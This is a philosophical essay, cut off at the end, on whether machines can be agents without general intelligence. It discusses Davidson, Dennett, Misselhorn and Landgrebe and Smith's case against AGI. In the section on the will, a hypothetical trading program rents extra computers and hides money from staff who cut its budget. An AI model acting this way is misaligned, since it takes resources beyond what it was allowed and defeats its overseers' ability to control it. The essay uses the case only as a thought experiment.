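# Can machines be agents without general intelligence? Cases between inanimate things and agents

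## Things, living things and thinkers: the terms and the gap between them

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to or in. A person who throws a stone is an agent and the stone is not. Philosophers have long disputed what else agency requires. The dispute hardly matters for people and stones, but it does matter for bacteria, infants, companies and machines, such as thermostats that keep a room at 20 degrees, programs that beat their own programmers at chess, and chatbots that book flights. All of these do more than a stone does, but it is much less clear whether they act.

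The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought the difficulty was partly one of vocabulary. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1999), he wrote that we have many vocabularies for describing nature when we regard it as mindless, and another for thought and intentional action, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". *Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne, 2017) reports his example that people talk of the "intentions" and "desires" of simple animals because they have no better way to explain what such animals do. *Davidson's Challenge*, a set of lecture notes on the origins of mind, contains his similar warning that anyone who tries to describe what is going on in the head of a small child who has a few words and utters them in appropriate situations "will fail for lack of the right sort of words".

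In a 1991 letter that Hutto and Satne print at the head of their paper, Davidson wrote that whether animals have beliefs has no importance in itself, since "one can use words as one pleases". But he added that anyone who wants to talk about thought before language has to explain precisely what they have in mind. The same is true of agency in machines, so coining new words would not be enough.

### Acting for a reason

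Most discussion of agency starts from Davidson's 1963 account of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of somebody flipping a light switch. She wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Together, this desire and belief cause the act and make it reasonable from her point of view (in the jargon, they "rationalise" it).

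Davidson had to argue for the causal half because followers of Wittgenstein held at the time that giving a reason for an act was quite different from giving its cause. He replied that people often have several reasons for what they do and act on only one, a point that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* also treats as central. For example, a man who visits his rich aunt may be fond of her and also want her to remember him in her will. Both reasons fit the visit equally well, so fit alone can't tell us which one he acted on. He acted on the one that caused the visit.

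The account also holds that a single event has many correct descriptions, and that a person may do it intentionally under some and not under others. If a prowler is in the bushes when the woman at the switch turns on the light, she also alerts him. She does not alert him intentionally, because she has no idea he is there. Similarly, "the program moved its bishop" and "the voltage in the chip changed" may describe one event, and the dispute is over whether any description of it involves a reason that belongs to the program.

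Beliefs and desires of this sort are propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content fits into a "that" clause, such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. On the standard account, intentional action is behaviour that the agent's beliefs and desires explain in both of the ways just described. A thing without propositional attitudes therefore does nothing intentionally, but this rules it out as an agent only if all agents must be able to act intentionally. Strasser and Wilby (2023) observe in *The AI-Stance* that philosophers have usually assumed this when discussing machines. On that assumption, whatever a machine does is mere behaviour, and all dealings with machines are tool use. Strasser and Wilby reject the assumption and speak of minimal agency, which has weaker conditions than those usually set for adult humans.

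### Strong AI and general intelligence

"Strong AI" is the philosopher John Searle's name for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Many writers now use the phrase loosely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle the range of problems humans handle, at least about as well as they do. These are different ideas, since a machine could have a mind without that range of ability, or the ability without a mind.

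Whether a machine has general intelligence is a separate question from whether it has a mind. Suppose a machine drafts contracts, traces a rattle to a loose heat shield, learns Portuguese for a job and talks a frightened caller through an emergency, all as well as competent people do, but believes, wants and feels nothing. AGI would then exist, but this would not support the thesis of strong AI. Searle held that mental states are as biological as digestion, so he had to view any programmed computer this way, however capable it became. Now suppose that a computer running a faithful simulation of a mouse's brain thereby has whatever mind a mouse has, including a few wants and some idea of where to find food. Strong AI would be true, but the machine would be no more capable than a mouse and so would not be AGI.

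So an argument that nobody can build AGI does not settle whether machines can be agents unless a further premise connects the two. Strasser and Wilby touch on one possible connection. They worry that if a machine must meet the full human requirements before its behavior can be explained by beliefs and desires, such explanations will have to wait for AGI, which in 2023 they did not expect any time soon. This requirement seems odd, because if mice have desires, they have them without general intelligence, and it is hard to see why a machine should need more. But Davidson had a reason for thinking that belief requires a certain breadth, and that reason would count against mice as well.

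### Why beliefs do not come singly

Strasser and Wilby present his argument through the example of somebody who intends to pour a cup of coffee. On the standard account, to say that she pours it intentionally is to credit her with a desire for a cup of coffee and a belief that tipping this pot over that cup will produce one. But her belief is about pouring coffee only if she has some idea of what pouring is, knows that liquids pour, and takes coffee to be a liquid. If she thought that the pot held a solid lump, tipping it would not make sense as a way to fill a cup. Her belief and desire would then not rationalise the movement, so it would not be an intentional action under the description "pouring a cup of coffee".

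The supporting beliefs depend on further beliefs. Nobody can believe that coffee is a liquid without some notion of what liquids do, and that notion requires others, such as those of vessels, spills and wetness. Couto (2022), in *Can There Be Thought Without Words?*, gives Davidson's parallel case of a belief about trees. A creature doesn't have to hold a fixed list of other beliefs, but unless it has a general stock of them (that trees grow and have leaves, that they don't fly), we have no grounds for calling any of its states a belief about trees rather than about something else.

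The beliefs must also cohere, because a desire and a belief explain an act only if the person more or less draws the conclusions that follow from what she thinks. Davidson wrote that to have a single propositional attitude is "to have a largely correct logic". He concluded from this holism of the mental that the difference between having any propositional attitudes and having none is "dramatic", since a creature cannot start with one belief and add others later.

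The first part of this argument is stronger than its conclusion. If contents depend on one another as they do in the coffee case, then nothing has exactly one belief. But this doesn't settle how many beliefs are enough or how well they must fit together, since "a general stock" and "largely correct" are both matters of degree. An animal with forty interlocking beliefs about seeds, nests and hawks would have all the mutual support among beliefs that the coffee example requires. Davidson needed more than holism to show that no creature without language is a thinker, and he had two further arguments.

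One concerns how finely thoughts differ from each other. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, sees it leap into a tree, and keeps barking at the bottom after the cat has slipped away. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is up the tree, but it is unclear whether the dog thinks of the cat as a cat, as an animal, or as something to chase. In Couto's version, Fido wags his tail because his owner, the President of the United States, has come home, and the question is whether Fido believes that the President has come home. A person can settle such a question by agreeing to one sentence and balking at another, but nothing Fido can do would settle it.

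The other argument concerns error. Davidson held that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which requires grasping that what it believes may be false. He thought it could get that concept only by interpreting what others say, though he conceded that both steps are open to question. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the point about error with the hammer orchid, a flower whose lip looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and carry off its pollen. In Murphy's view, the wasp has no belief that could be false, whereas a man in a comparable position might have a false belief about what he was embracing and might find out that he was wrong.

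Davidson's *The Second Person* argues that thought requires a second creature and speech. His example is a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. People say that the dog responds to the bell, but they could as well say that it responds to the vibrating air beside its ears or to activity in its nerves, since either would make it salivate without a bell. "The bell" seems the natural answer because people group bells together and notice a bell when the dog salivates. The bell counts as the cause because it is where a line from the dog to what it responds to crosses a line from the observer to what the observer notices. Davidson called this triangulation. Without a second creature, nothing settles what a creature is responding to, however complicated its responses. To have thoughts about bells, the creature must also know that it is one corner of such a triangle, and Davidson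 thought that only communication could give it that knowledge.

Hutto and Satne, who want to keep as much of Davidson's view as they can, do not think this proves his conclusion. Humans arrive at a view of the world that can be true or false by learning to interpret other people's speech, but Davidson did not show that this is the only way. The trouble with the dog does not show it either. If speech is the best evidence of thought, we have only poor evidence of thought in those who do not speak, but they may still think.

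### Infants, animals and gradual development

The most common objection to Davidson is based on what infants and animals can do. Strasser and Wilby cite studies in developmental and comparative psychology which suggest that very young children and some animals have the social abilities to take an active part in joint activities. Neither has anything like the coffee drinker's web of beliefs. Every adult was also once an infant, and every human has ancestors who did not talk. If attitudes come all together or not at all, then both our species and each child must have jumped from no thought to a complete system of it. The evidence points to a slower process, made up at least partly of steps that a child can learn. Hutto and Satne quote the philosopher John McDowell, who found that Davidson's position "smacks of magic", since it implies that thought arose in nature but nobody can ever say how.

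Davidson never denied that there are intermediate stages. His passage about the missing vocabulary describes them as coming before concepts such as intention and belief have "clear application", which leaves room for unclear application. He also opens "The Emergence of Thought" by saying that something emerges only from the point of view of a set of concepts, and that the universe is indifferent to those concepts. On this reading, the right to use a certain set of descriptions is what comes all at once. A toddler pushing pieces about a chessboard gets closer to playing chess gradually, over months, but nobody can checkmate anybody until most of the rules are in force together. Davidson can hold that belief is like checkmate in this respect without holding that anything in the child's brain changed suddenly.

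That seems a good defence against the charge of magic. But if the intermediate stages are real, we can no longer conclude that a creature without beliefs in the full sense is a mere mechanism, since it may be something we don't have a word for yet.

Couto offers Davidson another answer. People ascribe beliefs to a dog because this helps them understand and predict its behaviour. Ascribing beliefs to thermostats and heat-seeking missiles helps in the same way, but few people conclude that missiles literally believe things. Usefulness is therefore a good reason to ascribe beliefs, but it doesn't show that the ascriptions are true. Vervet monkeys are a harder test. Young vervets often give the wrong alarm call, adults appear to correct them, and they improve, which looks much like discovering a mistake. Davidson replied to such cases by comparing toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a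 bathtub so that it doesn't overflow. The behaviour improves, but nobody has acquired a concept. Couto concludes that Davidson was sceptical about animal thought but never meant to deny it outright, and compares his position to that of the philosopher Stephen Stich, who paraphrased his young son when asked whether animals have beliefs, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

Davidson's bathtub comparison is the weaker reply. A child trained by its parents does acquire concepts, and corrections of just this kind are a large part of how it does so. At some point the corrections must therefore begin to do more than plumbing does, and the comparison doesn't help to identify that point.

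Others have tried to supply what he said was missing. Strasser and Wilby follow a group of philosophers and psychologists who argue that a creature can have states that represent the world without having a rich web of attitudes, and that these states are enough for a good deal of joint activity. Hutto and Satne go further and drop content altogether. They say that Malcolm's dog is directed at the cat and at the tree, and that its feelings and wants may be richly connected with this, but that its attitudes have no content, so there is no answer to the question of what exactly it thinks about the cat or the tree. This removes the puzzle about the dog, but Hutto and Satne then need a way to distinguish being directed at a thing from merely responding to it, since a heat-seeking missile also follows its target.

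### Three ways of predicting a thing

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how observers predict what a thing will do. He distinguished three "stances" that an observer can take toward, for example, a chess computer. In the physical stance, the observer works out what the currents in its circuits will do. In the design stance, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the computer will do what its makers built it to do, which works until something breaks. In the intentional stance, the observer asks what beliefs and desires it would be rational for the computer to have, and expects it to act on them. An observer who assumes that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen will expect it to move the queen.

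The intentional stance is the only stance of practical use against most chess computers, even for an opponent who has the circuit diagram. Strasser and Wilby point out that the stance works more or less anywhere with a human being, but with a machine it works only inside the domain its makers had in mind. For example, assuming that a chess computer wants to protect its queen doesn't help anyone predict what it will do if the building catches fire. Whether having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance is a separate and much-disputed question.

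### Ladders and dimensions

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) describe levels of agency that might fill the gap between things and thinkers. They want to know which kinds of agency might be enough to make a machine matter morally for its own sake, perhaps even without consciousness. They first note that people use the word "agent" broadly. If an agent is anything that senses its environment and responds, then thermostats are agents. If it is anything that learns and pursues goals, then so is a very simple program that has learned to play noughts and crosses.

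They place three levels of agency above these broad uses. Intentional agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, which are roughly states that represent what is, what ought to be and what to do. Reflective agency adds the ability to form attitudes about one's own attitudes and to accept or reject them, as when a smoker wishes she did not want the next cigarette. Rational agency adds the ability to ask whether a belief, desire or action is justified, and to adopt principles as rules of conduct.

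Two older terms, instrumental and reflective rationality, fit onto this ladder. Instrumental rationality is choosing suitable means to a fixed end, and reflective rationality is choosing, weighing and revising the ends themselves. A driver who finds a way round a closed bridge is being instrumentally rational. If she asks herself whether the trip is worth making, she is being reflectively rational. An intentional agent could function with instrumental rationality alone.

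Borderline cases may be hard to place on these levels. If each level includes the one below it, so that nothing can examine its desires unless it has some, a puzzling machine should have every level up to some point and only part of the next. But Long and colleagues allow that every level comes in different kinds and degrees, and that many animals have a limited form of all three, so those animals don't belong to any single level. A chatbot can also produce a fluent assessment of which principles to live by, though it is doubtful whether it wants anything. If it doesn't, either the assessment isn't real or the levels don't build on each other in the order given.

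Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, has a gradual view with two dimensions, which she calls intelligence and autonomy. Autonomy here means running without outside intervention, not setting one's own ends, as in Kant. Animals, humans, groups and some machines all have a place in her scheme. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around the house unsupervised but has little intelligence. A chess program identifies what is relevant on the board, works out the legal moves and calculates which is most promising, but it does nothing until somebody starts a game. There may be no answer to which of them is nearer to being an agent, just as there is none to whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one. On a view like this, there are several kinds of borderline case, and two machines can both fall short of agency while having very little in common.

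Misselhorn counts the chess program as an agent and rejects the objection that its programmers really make the decisions. She argues that they can't, because they play much worse than the program and could not determine beforehand which move it will choose in a given position. Its behaviour is directed at a goal and suited to reaching it, and its makers can neither predict nor control that behaviour.

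Unpredictability is the weakest reason for counting the program as an agent, since nobody can predict a roulette ball either. Misselhorn grants that the unpredictability is a matter of what people know, because the software does fix the moves, but she replies that human beings would be in the same position if the world were deterministic. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a determined thing can't act. But the case for the program's agency then rests on its having a goal and pursuing it intelligently, and neither of her dimensions measures whether the goal is in any sense the program's own. A third dimension seems necessary, and perhaps more.

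Whichever layout is right, it will be unclear whether some things are agents. Some people wrongly conclude from the lack of a dividing line that agents don't really differ from everything else. Noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no first minute. Similarly, one could line up a thermostat, a bacterium, a bee, a dog, a toddler and an adult, and fill the spaces between them until each neighbour was barely distinguishable from the next. The thermostat still wouldn't be an agent. Others wrongly conclude from the difference between the ends of the row that there must be a line somewhere, with every candidate on one side or the other. Davidson's critics accuse him of this mistake, but on the more generous reading he didn't make it.

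Cases can be unclear for different reasons. We don't know all the facts about the dog, and better experiments might reveal more of them. But anyone can read a small program's code from beginning to end. If it is still unclear after that whether to call the program an agent, no experiment will help, and we have to decide what the word "agent" is for.

### Three claims and five questions

People who argue about machines and agency often defend different claims. One may hold that a machine is an agent, another that it is close to being one, and a third that people are right to treat it as one.

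Whether a machine is an agent depends on the machine and on the conditions for agency. Almost nothing except adult humans and children who can talk meets Davidson's conditions. A thermostat is an agent in the broadest sense that Long and colleagues mention, so in that sense it is true, but not very interesting, that machines can be agents without general intelligence.

Machines can be more or less close to being agents, but calling one close is uninformative unless we specify in what respect. A waxwork looks very much like a person but isn't becoming one, while an acorn can become an oak even though it looks nothing like one. Similarly, a program can behave much like an agent when the processes behind its behavior are hardly like an agent's at all, or it can have similar processes and behave very differently.

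Whether people are right to treat a machine as an agent is a separate question from whether it is one, because the first depends on what people have reason to do. Misselhorn remarks that playing against a chess program would be pointless if one did not see it as some kind of opponent, and that reason holds whether or not the program has beliefs by Davidson's standards. There are also different ways of treating something as an agent, and a reason for one may not be a reason for another. Dennett thinks it can be appropriate to take the intentional stance towards a chess computer because doing so helps people predict what it will do. That is no reason to hold the computer responsible, and Strasser and Wilby remark that it makes little sense to blame one's computer morally for breaking down halfway through an important job. Misselhorn thinks that machines can be agents, and even moral agents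 in a functional sense, without being responsible for anything. A few philosophers would reject the separation between being an agent and being rightly treated as one, because they think that being an agent is partly a matter of how others regard one.

Because the meaning of "agent" is disputed, it is more useful to ask about particular abilities and conditions. The following five questions apply to any candidate, and we can partly answer most of them before settling what a belief is.

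1. *Would it behave differently if its acts had different effects?* A stone rolls down a hill in the same way whether it will end up in a ditch or on a road. A dog that begs at table gives up, sooner or later, if begging never brings food. The effect of begging helps to explain why the dog begs, and without at least that much there is no sense in saying that a thing does something in order to bring something about. The change may come at once, or through learning, or only when a designer steps in, and it makes a difference which.

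2. *Is anything good or bad for it?* Drought is bad for a tomato plant, whoever owns the plant. Rust is bad for a car, but perhaps only because it is bad for the driver. Long and colleagues consider it plausible that a being with desires is better off when they are satisfied, even if it feels nothing, so there may be more than one way to earn a "yes".

3. *Where do its goals come from?* Evolution, upbringing, a designer, a user's instruction and a thing's own deliberation are all possible sources. An outside source can't be disqualifying by itself. Nobody chose to get hungry.

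4. *Can it find new means?* This is the test of instrumental rationality, and the closed bridge is the model for it. A thing with one fixed response to each situation will go on producing that response when it no longer works. A thing that tries another road, and above all one that nobody laid out for it in advance, is doing something that a list of its responses would not have predicted.

5. *Can it revise its ends?* This is the test of reflective rationality, and it is the hardest of the five. Many animals may fail it, and so may small children, which suggests that failing it does not rule out agency of some minimal kind. A machine that passed would have something that Long and colleagues place on the upper rungs of their ladder, and one would then want to know what it had revised its ends in the light of.

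## The argument that general machine intelligence is impossible, and what it leaves open

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think that nobody will ever build general machine intelligence, for mathematical reasons. They made the case in a 2022 book. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the limits of physics.

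Landgrebe and Smith would count a machine as an AGI if it coped with the problems of the human world about as adequately as humans do. They think many animals are intelligent too. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who held in the 1920s that an animal behaves intelligently when it suddenly does something that serves its goals in a situation new to it, without training or trial and error. An example would be a foraging parrot that gets past an obstacle of a kind it has never met. Humans can also think about matters unrelated to survival. Landgrebe and Smith think no computer will match even a crow or a rabbit.

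Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument with page references. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows.

1. Engineers can build a device that meets a specification only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.
2. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
3. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, namely the brain and the body it belongs to.
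4. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith require the model to be "adequate", meaning accurate enough for the purpose, and "synoptic", meaning engineers could use it to build or emulate the system. An adequate model does not have to be exact. For example, a tide table that is ten centimetres out is adequate for most harbours.

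Engineers often build things whose behaviour they can't calculate, even if the first premise seems obvious for bridges. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car's tyres, so engineers have to test the tyres instead. Landgrebe has also compared the design of AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, to alchemy, because its designers tried different data and architectures until something worked. If testing is good enough for tyres and proteins, the lack of a model of intelligence doesn't by itself stop anyone from building intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore also claim that whatever the designers end up with will be an algorithm, and that no algorithm can do what a complex system does.

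### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if people can predict its behaviour using logic and the laws of physics. The solar system, a toaster and a car radio are examples, as is a nuclear reactor until it gets out of control. Everything that runs on a computer is a logic system, including a language model, which they describe as a very long equation with billions of parameters. They list seven properties of complex systems that prevent this kind of prediction.

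1. *Change.* New kinds of parts, and new ways for them to interact, can appear at any time. A language changes like this whenever somebody coins a word.
2. *Interactions that depend on the parts.* Mass and velocity are enough to predict how billiard balls will collide. In a living cell, different molecules do different jobs, and some of them change jobs. The results are irregular and hard to repeat, as they are on the stock market.
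3. *Overlapping forces.* Several forces act at once and may affect each other. Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example is a guest who is trying to lose weight when the host offers a chocolate éclair.
4. *Non-ergodic phase spaces.* A system's phase space is the set of all the states it could be in. Over a long enough time, the molecules of a gas in a sealed container spend time in each region of this space in proportion to the region's size. This is what "ergodic" means here, and it lets physicists work out from averages what will happen when they heat the container. Averages don't work in this way for complex systems.
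5. *Drivenness.* The system takes in energy and uses it up, and it never settles into an equilibrium. Plants do this with sunlight.
6. *Context-dependence.* The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting, and its behaviour depends on the surroundings. Gravity affects the moon in the same way every night, but people behave differently at a funeral and at a football match.
7. *Chaos.* Tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. To predict what a brain will do, scientists would have to measure the state of its neurons far more finely than any instrument can.

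Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex and that logic systems have none of them. Strictly speaking, this would make a refrigerator complex, since it takes in energy and gives off heat. They answer that this drivenness is irrelevant to an engineered device's main function. For example, we can predict what a computer will calculate without knowing how warm it is getting.

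That's reasonable, but people who believe in AGI can say the same about the brain. Rapaport grants that the brain is a complex system, but asks whether thinking has to be one and what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a partly turbulent way. But a computer's circuits also produce heat when they calculate, and the heat plays no part in the calculation. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that people think as well as they do because of the turbulence, not just that turbulence is present.

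### Whether an imperfect copy would do

Rapaport's paper appeared in a 2024 symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. Landgrebe and Smith replied to every contributor. Hastings (2024) notes in her symposium introduction, *In Our Own Image*, that they maintained that recent progress in AI had not shaken their thesis.

Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and that nobody can model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". Neither claim covers future mathematics. Smith came close to admitting this in the University at Buffalo's press release for the book, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). He said that overcoming the barriers would take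 a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe didn't expect one soon. This is a good reason to expect a long wait, but the invention of calculus was itself a revolution of nearly that size.

Landgrebe and Smith take a stronger position in their reply to Rapaport. They say that human mathematical ability, probably for biological reasons, extends only to regularities, and that complex systems behave irregularly. If that is right, no future mathematics will help. But this is a conjecture about the human mind, much less certain than the theorems about computation that they also rely on.

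Rapaport's other objection is to the fourth premise. He distinguishes simulating what someone does from emulating it. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures because it gets the same total, by whatever method. To emulate her, it would have to follow the same steps. Rapaport thinks that AGI needs only simulation, and that even this may be imperfect. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars with the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, and it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

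They answer that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. Nobody understands how a parrot solves a new problem, let alone how a person does, so, they say, nobody has any idea how to emulate either to any degree of accuracy. This answers the complaint about perfection, but it doesn't address the calculator, whose makers built it without knowing how the clerk's brain did sums.

### Coping without a complete model

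People live among complex systems such as weather, markets and elections without complete models of any of them. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, doubts that they cope well enough to suggest that human brains do something computers can't. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters sometimes elect con men without realising it. People don't cope if coping means doing as well as somebody with complete models would, and if it means muddling through with rules of thumb, computers can follow those too.

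Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon attacks is bad, but deny making it in the book. They add that humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche and can apply their intelligence to any subject. Even if that is true, people could still be fairly bad at predicting most of what they can think about.

In an earlier review of the book, Simon (2023) also distinguished emulating a particular person from building a machine with human-level intelligence. Forecasters can't say which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to write a program that makes every choice you would make, as uploading you would require. AGI requires only something new with human-level intelligence, which needn't be as complex as a human. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a sampling drum machine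 of the 1980s that couldn't reproduce all the small irregularities in a human drummer's timing but that people still used to make music. He admits that his argument doesn't show that human-level intelligence can run on a computer, only that the argument from complexity hasn't ruled it out.

Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that a computer whose output resembles that of a complex system has not become a complex system. But on their own definition, a machine that coped with the problems of the human world about as well as people do would be an AGI, whatever kind of system it was. A simulated hurricane doesn't blow off any roofs, but a program that simulates adding does add, and coping looks more like adding in this respect. It is much less clear whether a program that simulated wanting something would want it.

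### What counts as a machine

Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings wonder whether engineers have to plan an artificial system completely, or whether they could design one that mixes with the world, so that the kind of influences that produced human intelligence would act on it too. Landgrebe and Smith call this science fiction. In their view, a machine is a logic system that people have planned in order to get some intended behaviour. They argue that its phase space is fixed, so it can't evolve, and that nobody can engineer an evolutionary process because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works.

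But if a machine is a logic system by definition, it follows almost immediately that no machine is a complex system. An artefact that did evolve would not count as a machine. Simon mentions neural organoids, which are assemblies of living nerve cells that people can program. Someone asking whether a neural organoid could be an agent will not care much whether it is called a machine.

Even ordinary programs are hard to fit into the scheme. In Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours, but in general you can only find out what a large pattern will do by running it. Simon also points out that a neural network's parameters change throughout its training, and that the process can be close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith respond to the Game of Life as they do to language models, saying that it can mimic some of the output of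 a complex system but remains a logic system. This suggests that they sometimes use "predictable" to mean only that a thing follows known rules, and such a thing can still surprise the people who wrote the rules.

### New situations

One of their claims can be tested by experiment. They say that general intelligence requires the ability to respond to novel situations, and that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts related to its training material. Similarly, they don't consider AlphaGo intelligent, even though it plays Go better than any human.

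In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, an organisation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems, released a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of the games, whereas leading AI models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. These first scores are weak evidence about later models, which Landgrebe and Smith's claim also covers.

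A score also depends on the harness, the software that shows a model what is happening in the game and passes on its moves. If people tailor the harness to one model, they may deserve some of the credit for a good score.

If a model did well with a harness that nobody had tailored to it, this would be hard to reconcile with the claim that such models can respond only to what pertains to their training, unless nearly everything pertains to it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that players learn these games by trial and error, which Scheler's definition excludes. But people have to learn them the same way, and it would be odd to say that they aren't using their intelligence when they do. A better answer is that every game has fixed rules and runs on a computer, so all of them are logic systems. A machine might learn a hundred new games and still be very bad at the things Landgrebe and Smith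 say machines can't do, such as looking after young children in a playground or silencing a heckler with a witty reply.

### The missing will

Even if the whole argument against AGI succeeds, it matters less for agency than Landgrebe and Smith's second conclusion, that computers can never have a will. Simon had remarked that even if computation has limits, machines might still be better than people at the tasks involved in seeking power, as people are better at them than chimpanzees. Landgrebe and Smith replied that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers can never have.

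They see two ways a machine might get a will. Somebody might engineer it, but this would take a mathematical model of the will, which they think nobody can make. Or a will might evolve among machines, but nobody can recreate the environment of biological evolution or the hominids that evolved in it. If neither way is possible, no machine will ever want anything, including to take over the world.

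The impossibility of AGI does not imply that machines can't have wills. Chimpanzees have wills, by Landgrebe and Smith's own account, but lack human-level intelligence. As far as the argument against AGI shows, a machine could fall just as far short of human intelligence and still have a will. The stronger claim that no machine could match a crow's intelligence doesn't rule out machine wills either. Intelligence in Scheler's sense is sudden insight into a new situation, and a toad that never has such insight might still want a fly.

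General ability also doesn't give a machine a will. An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues that people perform intellectual tasks because they want something else, such as to make a name for themselves or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong, rather than for the sake of the tasks themselves. On this view, describing a task as purely intellectual leaves out the person who had a reason to do it. If that is right, a machine could learn every intellectual task that humans perform without wanting anything.

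So the claim that machines can't have a will needs its own premise. The premise that nobody can model the will faces the earlier objection that engineers can sometimes build what they can't model. A machine's will also wouldn't have to be a copy of anybody's. Nor does a will seem to require hominid evolution, since crows appear to have one.

*Where this is no will there is no way* (Thomson 2023), an interview about the book, reports a simpler reason, which is that algorithms are not the sort of thing that can want, desire or intend. On this view, the will behind ChatGPT belongs to the people who made it and the people who use it. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that machines have no consciousness and therefore no intentional states. If this is correct, no program can have a will, even one with general intelligence, and the seven properties of complex systems are irrelevant. But it isn't obviously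 correct. Chemical reactions don't seem like the sort of thing that can want anything either, and animals consist of them. People make machines for their own purposes, but that doesn't settle the question either, since parents sometimes have children for their own purposes and the children turn out to have wills.

Whether a machine can have a will also depends on what a will is. Imagine that a firm sets a program to make as much profit as possible from trading. The program finds that it earns more with more computers, so it rents them. When the staff decide to cut its budget, it moves the money to an account they can't reach. Suppose it feels nothing. If a will has to be conscious, the program doesn't have one, but it has still acquired money and computers and kept them from people who wanted them back. That seems close enough to seeking power to worry the firm. If having a will only means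 pursuing an end by new means when the old ones fail, the program has a will, and Landgrebe and Smith have to explain why nobody could build it.

They come closest to the premise they need when they discuss energy. Living things obtain it for themselves and use it to survive and reproduce, whereas a machine depends on an outside supply and stops when somebody cuts off that supply. This is a claim about life, so it would count against a machine's agency at any level of intelligence. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues against machine agency on similar grounds.

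### Ruling without wanting to

Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, accepts that AGI is impossible but finds the book's subtitle, "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", much too cheerful. He doubts that ruling the world takes general intelligence, and cites the politicians of the last decade as a reason. He worries about what technology does to the people who use it, especially that they lose skills they no longer practise, and doesn't mean that machines will literally govern.

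One of his examples is the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in 1995 when its GPS antenna moved out of place. The system kept giving positions, but they were wrong, and the crew trusted them for thirty hours. An officer failed to see an important buoy and didn't report this. The ship ran aground on a sandbar.

The navigation system greatly influenced that voyage, but it was not an agent. It would have given the same wrong positions even if they had led the ship safely into harbour, so it does not meet the condition in the first of the five questions, which asks whether a thing would behave differently if its acts had different effects. A drought can also determine what happens to a whole country without aiming at that outcome. Fjelland's worry is serious, and it would be just as serious if no machine ever came close to agency.

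However, a machine can have influence and also be sensitive to it. Fjelland mentions the billions of people who walk about with a phone in one hand, many of them looking at the screen. Software that shows them more of whatever kept them looking yesterday changes its behaviour according to its effects. It passes the test that the ship's navigation system fails, and would do so even with only one user.

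West (2024), in *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) is conceivable*, is more interested in how AI systems seem to people. He admits these systems get a lot wrong, but says intelligent humans do too. He thinks it has become a distinct possibility to build a system that looks like AGI to humans, and to make it semi-autonomous, so that it does more than respond to one input after another. Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can infer intelligence from output, and that a language model merely computes the likeliest continuation of the text it receives.

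Even if they are right, this is an objection to calling the system intelligent, not to West's point about semi-autonomy. Misselhorn's robot vacuum cleaner runs unsupervised with very little intelligence, so West's semi-autonomous system could exist even if AGI is impossible. We would still have to ask where the system's goals came from, and whether anything was good or bad for it.

We can ask whether machines can be agents without first settling whether AGI is possible. Strasser and Wilby ask this question, though they think only that AGI is unlikely any time soon. Someone who accepts Landgrebe and Smith's proof that AGI is impossible can ask it too, because Landgrebe and Smith allow that animals have wills without human-level intelligence, so the lack of such intelligence can't be what disqualifies a machine. If the proof fails and someone builds an AGI, people will still have to ask whether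 it is an agent.

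## The thermostat: the simplest machine said to have beliefs and goals

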